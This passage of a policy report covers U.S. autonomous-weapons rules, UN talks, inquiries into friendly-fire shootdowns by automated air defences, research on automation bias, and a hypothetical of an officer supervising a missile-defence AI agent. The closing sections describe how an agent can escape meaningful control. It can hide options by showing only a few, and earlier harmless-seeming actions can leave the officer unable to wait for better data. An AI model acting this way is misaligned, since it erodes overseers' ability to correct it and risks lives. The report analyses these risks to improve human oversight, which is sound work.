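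Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through it, and a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The review may discourage risky proposals, or nearly all proposals may fit an exemption. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification of these waivers.

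In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. The survey gives some evidence of how well projects follow the wider AI guidelines to which the directive refers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the directive itself requires monitoring after fielding.

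### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, set a deadline of 3 September for a new version of the directive and requires a review every year. Its stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software can't be a link in it. It also calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, though the department could have issued one without publishing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

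Military doctrine is moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual anticipates AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that has allowed supervised automatic fire since 2012, unless the official was excluding older rule-based systems such as Phalanx. The passage on autonomy is in a chapter about the future, so it does not change what any battery is currently permitted to do.

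On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and start about a year later. Each service will add a component command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. By December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the planners, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

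None of the announced plans transfers the authority to engage targets. The services equip and train American forces, and regional commanders use them, so a command with service-like powers would mainly affect which weapons a battery receives and how soon. That could still matter a great deal to the allies, because Hegseth wants to bring buying and operations closer together. If batteries receive new software every few weeks, an ally that agreed to one set of automatic modes may soon be working beside batteries that use a different set.

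### The UN talks

The directive binds only the American military. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

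About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers now want a process outside the convention, where no single state could block it. This could produce a treaty faster, but the countries that make many of the weapons might stay out.

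Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) sets out the usual definition in the talks, which is close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The usual definition covers Phalanx in automatic mode, as well as Aegis and Patriot. The working texts that the experts' chair circulated in earlier rounds took the same approach and do not appear to exempt defensive systems as a class.

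The strictest proposals would not necessarily ban missile defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A battery that fires only at missiles would be restricted, probably with limits on where, when and at what it may fire, much like those a careful captain already sets. Crewed aircraft are a harder case because the battery aims at a machine with a pilot inside, and a state could argue that this counts as targeting a person.

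A treaty without the United States would create a further problem for shared systems. Belgium, a NATO member, was one of seven countries that proposed negotiations on binding rules before the conference, along with Brazil, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. If Belgium accepted limits that the United States rejected, the two could share a network but have different laws on the same setting. They would have to agree beforehand whether a Belgian officer may switch on a mode that only American law allows, or pass a track to an American battery that is already using that mode.

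## How well people supervise automated air defences

American policy allows systems to fire automatically under supervision, on the assumption that a trained person will notice when the system is wrong and stop it. The most detailed evidence on whether people do this comes from official inquiries into accidents. These inquiries show how supervision fails, but not how often, because nobody opens an inquiry when a supervisor correctly rejects a target.

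Most of the accidents below involve both machine error and human error. In a machine error, the sensors or software give the crew false information or act when they should not. In a human error, the right information is available but people misread it, ignore it or fail to pass it on.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

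The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's recordings show an aircraft that climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and answered the radio query with a civilian code. But the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

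The mistake probably began with the query equipment. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas airport, but the area from which his console accepted replies did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds the console kept accepting replies from the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and the operator announced that the contact was an F-14. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes that failure partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure.

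A petty officer then repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display showed it climbing. He may have read out the distance instead of the altitude. The investigators also considered "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit the attack he expects. The captain's air defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his console but passed the reports on without doing so. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. One officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

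Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, while one of his guns was jammed and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the consoles. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, blamed stress, fixation and the distortion of data, and recommended no punishment. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. General George Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer.

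USS Sides, another American warship about 33 km away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged it harmless, and some of his crew recognised a civilian flight. Their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them and they were not in the gunfight, but a calmer crew could judge the aircraft correctly from the available information.

The inquiry might have accepted the crew's version if it had not had the recordings. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when the missiles hit. It was actually at 13,500 feet, and its wreckage fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute later.

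### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's system wrongly displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent a radio query and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

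The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not use a simpler set of friendly codes because they weren't loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the air traffic. The Ministry of Defence concluded that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

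The crew had the authority and a working means to hold fire, but almost no information beyond the machine's label. The operators' actions explain much less of what happened than the errors people made earlier, when they chose the criteria, planned the training and sent the battery into action without its radios.

The two allies also described the accident differently. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American account, attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and clears the crew of negligence. The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of them about how the Americans had programmed Patriot, trained its crews or operated it. The accounts are compatible, but an ally that read only the American one might have repaired its transponders and asked for no changes to Patriot.

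On 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that investigators attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same inquiry, adds that the batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers broke launch procedures. The public summary did not specify which procedures, and it does not seem to have included how much time the crews had.

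Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, gives more detail in his 2018 book *Army of None*. On his account, a false ballistic missile track appeared and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. If Scharre is right, the system produced the false track itself, and confusion about the mode meant that nobody had the chance to reject it.

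The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. According to SpaceNews's report on the review's summary, the panel found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. The panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had properly fixed it, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

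### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were coming in to land on an American carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier group, and it fired after an attack by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

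When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, its crew believed they were shooting at Houthi cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several equipment faults behind that belief. The system for querying aircraft had failed repeatedly during the voyage, and the people on watch didn't know it was down that night. A crew that thinks this system works will treat a missing reply as a sign of danger, but with the system down, a missing reply was almost no evidence of a threat. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft was also unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems of its own.

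People elsewhere had better information than the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer in the carrier group noticed that a supposed missile was marked as friendly, and that soon afterwards someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire.

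U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), published a year later, blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. The investigators also held the captain responsible, because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The 1988 inquiry had judged Rogers mainly by what he believed at the time, and he might have fared worse under the later standard.

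The query fault also affected other American warships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. When ships share a software fault, one may not be able to catch another's mistake. Allied navies that use Aegis have good reason to ask whether their ships had the same problem.

### Tower 22

Supervisors can also fail to react to a real threat. The drone strike on Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people. The Intercept (2024) reported an early finding that nobody had detected the drone. The Army's full investigation, obtained by The Washington Post (2025), found that an unknown object had appeared on the radar display four minutes before the explosion.

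The radar could not show whether the object was a drone. The watch team was using its camera to follow a friendly drone as it landed, and nobody treated the other object as a threat, although the crew had been warned about 90 minutes earlier that local militias were discussing an attack. Crew members later recalled seeing only two objects, which they had taken for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

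The outpost had no interceptors, so a looser weapons control order would probably have made little difference. Commanders had refused the outpost's request for a system that could shoot down drones because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. The crew could still have tried electronic jamming or sent people to the bunkers, and four minutes would have been enough to sound the alarm.

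The investigators blamed the watch team for failing to assess the object, and the team's leaders for poor training and unclear roles. An enlisted soldier was in charge of the night shift, and the team did not feel fully entitled to make important decisions. They were also tired after a series of 12-hour shifts. The Army disciplined four officers. The watch team's superiors had also underestimated the danger and denied them better equipment, so it's hard to give the team all the blame.

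### Why supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people follow a bad recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine has not raised an alarm. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students without an automated aid missed 3% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with a mostly reliable aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to flag.

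In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how much people rely on AI advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were surveyed members of the public, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a trained crew under attack. But a short introductory course could conceivably make operators more confident without improving their judgement much.

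A small medical trial from 2025 supports that worry. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Some received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. General training in AI did not protect them, although missile crews may react to bad advice differently from doctors.

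Skills also fade when people stop using them. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% of those done without the aid afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

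Operators can also have lapses of attention, even when they doubt the machine and have kept up their skills. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Targets can be rare in air defence too, where a crew may watch for months without seeing a real attack.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent much of his career on the Patriot missile system, wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He argues that automation leaves operators with long periods of monitoring, which people do badly, followed by a sudden decision about whether to overrule the machine. That decision demands more expertise than the old manual job did, but the Army had treated automation as a reason to expect less of its crews.

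Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of several accidents. They found that the operator's role has gradually become smaller and harder, since operators have only seconds to judge a process they can't fully see. They also warn that governments may come to accept this weak control as normal, which bears directly on the UN talks. Their method can show that weak control is common, but not how often a supervisor prevents a mistake.

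Some researchers place more weight on organisations. In November 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared Patriot and Aegis and argued that the Army and Navy had built different habits around similar machines. The Army had encouraged reliance on automatic operation, while the Navy put more emphasis on the captain's judgement and close knowledge of the system. The comparison rests on case histories. A service's habits may matter a great deal, but they did not stop an Aegis ship from firing at two friendly jets a month later, when its query system was broken and the crew didn't know.

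### Two thousand friendly tracks and ten hostile ones

Even very accurate software can produce many false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose a network follows 2,000 friendly and 10 hostile tracks, and its software flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 0.5% of the friendly ones. On average, it will flag 9.9 hostile tracks and 10 friendly ones, so about half of its alarms will be false.

*Chance that an alarm is right = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10) ≈ 50%.*

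An operator who hears that the software is "99% accurate" may assume that an alarm is almost certainly right, even when the chance is only about 50%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of attackers and the rate of false alarms. In every row, there are 2,000 friendly tracks and the software catches 99% of the hostile ones.

| Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
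|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every hostile track, which would barely help because the ten false alarms would remain. A symbol on the screen also deserves more trust during a mass attack than on a quiet night, although the software may display it identically.

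A supervisor can improve these odds if she has evidence of her own. If she recognises nine of the ten friendly aircraft that set off false alarms, only one false alarm remains. But if the software raised those alarms because the aircraft failed to answer a radio query, and she can only check by sending the same query again, she will probably approve all ten alarms. She could become more sceptical, but if she then also rejects a fifth of the true alarms, about two hostile missiles get through.

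In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's error rate was small relative to the number of coalition sorties but still too high. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot shot down two of these aircraft and targeted a third, fewer than one per 10,000 sorties. But it engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so the two aircraft made up 18% of its engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

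Experience can also mislead a crew about how likely an aircraft is to be an airliner. In the month before the Vincennes shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, 125 of them Iranian military and two of them airliners. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights passed through the area in a single week that July. Sailors who judged by the aircraft they had challenged would have concluded that a suspicious contact was almost never an airliner, because they had left out the airliners that nobody had needed to challenge.

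### Whether people would do better alone

Supporters of automation can point to its successes. Patriot destroyed all nine of the Iraqi missiles it engaged in 2003, and the defenders chose not to engage another six because of where they were predicted to land. The Defense Science Board called the system a "substantial success" despite the shootings, according to MIT Technology Review. In the Red Sea, American warships have shot down hundreds of Houthi drones. Nobody knows how many people would have died without these defences, but one missile can kill a great many. In 1991 a software fault caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia to miss an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to an official report quoted by The Register (2004). That fault led to more deaths than Patriot's two fatal mistakes in 2003 combined.

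People also make fatal mistakes without an automated weapon. The GAO recounts that in 1994 two American F-15 pilots looked at two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, even though an American radar aircraft was monitoring the area. All 26 people on board died. In 1987 the crew of USS Stark failed to fire at two incoming Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. Rogers and his crew remembered the Stark, which made them more afraid of waiting too long.

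This is a strong argument against returning to manual air defence. In the earlier example, the software reduced 2,010 tracks to about 20, which one person, spending 5 seconds on each, could check in under two minutes. The argument supports automatic fire less strongly, because a defence can use software to sort the tracks and still have a well-informed person approve each launch when time allows. The public record does not show which arrangement saves more lives, because armed forces do not publish how often supervisors rejected targets correctly or by mistake.

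### Changes with evidence behind them

The best-supported change to training is to let operators experience the machine's mistakes. In a 2008 experiment with 24 engineering students, Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared students who had seen an automated aid fail during training with students who had only been told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. After the Vincennes shooting, Fogarty similarly recommended that practice attacks include targets that fly like airliners and send civilian codes.

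Another tested method is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did. However, participants disliked the designs that helped them most, and the method takes time, so it would suit an unidentified aircraft half an hour away better than a missile eight seconds away.

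The evidence for design changes comes mostly from tracing the causes of individual accidents. If the Vincennes operator's query area had moved with the aircraft he selected, he would probably not have received the false F-14 reply. Fogarty asked the Navy to look into linking the two and to consider showing altitude on the large screens. The British board's case for narrower missile criteria is equally direct, and the base-rate arithmetic supports it, since fewer false alarms improve the odds more than better detection does. However, narrow criteria could miss a weapon that nobody knew the enemy had.

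Crews also need to know when their own equipment has failed. After the Tornado shooting, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that cockpits have a warning for every kind of transponder failure and that a controller check each transponder after take-off. The Gettysburg accident suggests that ships need a similar warning for the system that queries transponders. If a display had clearly shown that this system was down, the watch team would have known to disregard the lack of replies.

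There is less evidence that the broader reforms work. The Army shortened night shifts at Tower 22 from 12 hours to eight and assigned more leaders to the base. Defense Daily's *Army Taking Command And Control, Training, And Education Lessons* reports wider changes to its counter-drone training. The Navy began 15 training initiatives after the Gettysburg accident. These changes are sensible given what the investigators found, but the services have yet to show that they reduce errors. They could test this by adding false tracks and friendly aircraft with dead transponders to exercises, without warning the crews, and recording how often supervisors stop the launch.

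## How human supervision of AI agents works

The weapons in those accidents followed fixed rules, some of them badly written. The American military now also uses AI agents to prepare options for commanders, while it builds the command software for Golden Dome. An agent is in some ways harder to supervise than a Patriot battery, because nobody has specified in advance what it will do with each track.

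### Golden Dome's command software

The United States wants Golden Dome to defend its territory against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, among other threats. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), Guetlein told senators that the technology already exists and that the difficulty is combining it across many organisations. He put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully met the president's order. Guetlein says such estimates describe a different system, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the actual system.

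In January 2026 Guetlein's first priority for the next two years was a basic command-and-control system, followed by integrating interceptors into it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Nine companies are developing the software together, and he wanted an integrated version by the summer, according to the military communications association AFCEA. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Scale AI, Aalyria and Swoop are working on the project along with Anduril and Palantir.

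A THAAD battery, a Patriot battery and an Aegis warship each have their own radar and software, and Guetlein wants them to work as one system. In August he said AI would mainly combine data from military, commercial and sometimes allied sensors, but would also help choose the best weapon for each threat, guide the engagement and judge the result, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, whose task force is preparing the system for use, calls the aim "any sensor, best shooter" in Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. An officer might then approve a launch from a battery she has never visited, using a radar she has never worked with, and would depend on the software to show her how far to trust either.

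Guetlein described two stages in September. By 2028 the programme would combine existing equipment to defend against a rogue state or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including directed energy weapons such as lasers. Defense Daily suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the present interceptors in Alaska, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and US Strategic Command. Its operators would have minutes to decide how to respond to a few North Korean warheads in mid-flight, but much less time if a submarine near the coast fired a missile at Washington.

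The programme held its first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the tests were designed to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He plans larger tests over the next year if Congress funds them. The public accounts do not describe what the operators did, so they do not yet show how well people can supervise the system.

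### Who decides that the threat has accelerated

Guetlein's September plan, which adds automation as the threat accelerates, does not specify who makes that change. A month earlier, he had said he wanted "the warfighter" to select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily. A person would therefore probably set the level, but he did not specify that person's rank, the evidence they would need or the procedure for reducing automation again.

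The chain of command is also unfinished. Rafferty's task force belongs to US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. A planning session in February 2026 produced a concept of operations, but in October the task force still had to settle the roles of three operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. Suppose the Florida centre detects 20 possible cruise missiles off the coast while the Colorado centres detect no threat in space. If one officer can raise the level of automation for the whole network, software may also gain permission to fire at rockets that nobody considers a threat.

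For interceptors in orbit, the officer would have to raise the level of automation before she saw a launch, because a solid-fuel missile may leave no time for a decision afterwards. She would have to rely on intelligence that an attack was likely. Such intelligence is often ambiguous, and a crisis can last for weeks. The system might therefore spend most of a crisis, when shooting down the wrong rocket would be most dangerous, in its most automatic setting.

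A single setting for a system's level of automation is probably too crude. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Their ten-point scale includes machines that act only with a person's approval, machines that allow a limited time for a veto, and machines that act and then inform the person. Golden Dome could combine sensor data with no human involvement and still require approval for every launch. An outsider told only that the system had become more automated could not tell whether it now tracked threats faster or no longer needed human approval to launch.

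Some officials and contractors want people to do much less. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says the command system must make its decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*). That speed matters when sensors pass tracks to one another, but rarely for the decision to launch, because the interceptor then flies for many seconds or minutes. Porter's argument is much stronger for a mass attack or for interceptors in orbit than for the system planned for 2028.

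Automation could also shrink the crew. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who described moving people from in the loop to on the loop and cutting the number needed for fire control from a dozen to two. The Navy blamed the Gettysburg shooting partly on a lack of colleagues willing to speak up, and in a crew of two each operator would have only one colleague who could do so.

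### What the Pentagon's agents do now

The Pentagon's main public project for AI agents in combat decisions is Agent Network. Hegseth ordered it on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Pentagon's present name for itself. The strategy gave the project a wide remit, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) The department's launch announcement in June, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, described a narrower role, in which agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds, but do not "autonomously select or strike targets".

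That promise covers only the final choice. If the agents show a commander three of forty options, they have already ruled out the other thirty-seven, and she may never learn what those were.

Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply much of the software. The project builds on Palantir's Maven, a targeting and mapping system that every regional command already uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The project's partners are the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Northern Command, whose requirements Guetlein says Golden Dome must meet, is not one of them.

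No public document shows agents of this kind in Golden Dome's command software. Defense One obtained official slides in 2025 that mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain it, and it could be ordinary pattern recognition and optimisation. Palantir reportedly works on both projects, but a common supplier doesn't prove a shared design. The two could still overlap overseas. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system could move to American forces abroad. Sean Gainey, a retired general who led the Army's missile defence command, thinks its design could support regional defences too, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*.

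The Pentagon is introducing agents faster than it can set rules for them. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its people are comfortable with agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official outside Agent Network says that many offices are building their own agents and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Hegseth openly accepted some of this risk, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does something other than what people intended.

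### Supervising an agent step by step

No armed force seems to have published a procedure for supervising an agent in missile defence. The following example is invented, but it draws on ordinary air defence practice and the way current agents work. An officer is defending two cities and an air base, and an agent helps her manage the radars and choose interceptors.

Before her shift, the officer tells the agent to track every object approaching the region, gather more data on the doubtful ones and propose interceptors. She also limits where and when it may operate and which radars it may redirect. If she writes "avoid unnecessary risk to civilian aircraft", the agent has to interpret the phrase, and it may interpret it differently on another night. Access controls are firmer, because an agent without the credentials to command a launcher cannot launch an interceptor, however it interprets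 its instructions.

Someone first has to know what an operator's job includes. In 2025 the Army planned to start by defining what people do at each operator terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). This is sensible, but the list could easily miss things operators do without being told, such as noticing that a neighbouring battery has gone quiet.

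**The proposal.** During the night, the agent proposes firing at an object it calls track 4. If the screen shows only "hostile, 96%", the officer has nothing to check. Suppose it also shows that the object did not answer the radio query, that the query system last worked 24 minutes ago, that no flight plan matches and that 48 seconds remain to fire. She then knows to ignore the missing reply, because the query system may be down, and to look for other evidence. A good proposal also includes the next-best option and what the agent could not find out.

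The agent needs permission for some actions but not others. A reasonable way to divide them is by how easily the crew can undo each one.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a radar for another look at an object | The agent may act alone | The radar can return to its earlier task almost at once |
| Turn a radar away from a quiet sector | The agent gives notice and waits 15 seconds | A missile could cross the sector while nobody is watching |
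| Launch an interceptor | The officer must consent | Nobody can put the interceptor back |
| Change the priority of a city, or the agent's own permissions | A senior commander must consent | The change affects every later proposal |

Suppose an agent announces that it will turn a radar away unless an officer vetoes the move within 15 seconds. She might need 3 seconds to notice the message, 7 to read it, 12 to check another display and 2 to press the key, or 24 in total. She would have to object on instinct, before she finishes checking, so her silence is not evidence that she agreed. If two notices arrive together, she needs up to 48 seconds to respond to the later one. The designers could treat silence as a refusal if waiting is safe; otherwise, a commander should authorise the action beforehand and accept that nobody will review it at the time.

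An agent can also remove an officer's options before it asks for her consent. Suppose it turned the radar north 40 seconds ago, and an object has since appeared in the south. The track is poor, so the officer has to choose between firing on weak evidence and leaving a city undefended. She can still veto the launch, but because of an earlier action that seemed harmless, she can no longer wait for better data. Limits on the agent therefore have to cover the combined effect of several actions. For example, they could forbid it to leave any sector unwatched for more than 10 seconds without her consent.

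An order to stop an agent does not necessarily stop what the agent has started. Suppose an officer approves a launch, and the launcher will fire 4 seconds after it receives the order. Three seconds into that delay, she sees a mistake and presses stop, but the message takes 2 seconds to arrive, so the interceptor has already launched. The crew can then only destroy it in flight, if that type of interceptor allows this. An orbiting interceptor that has fired its engine to leave its orbit usually can't return to it, so the defence would lose it even if the stop order came in time to spare the target. The stop order must also reach any other agents that the first agent has given work to.

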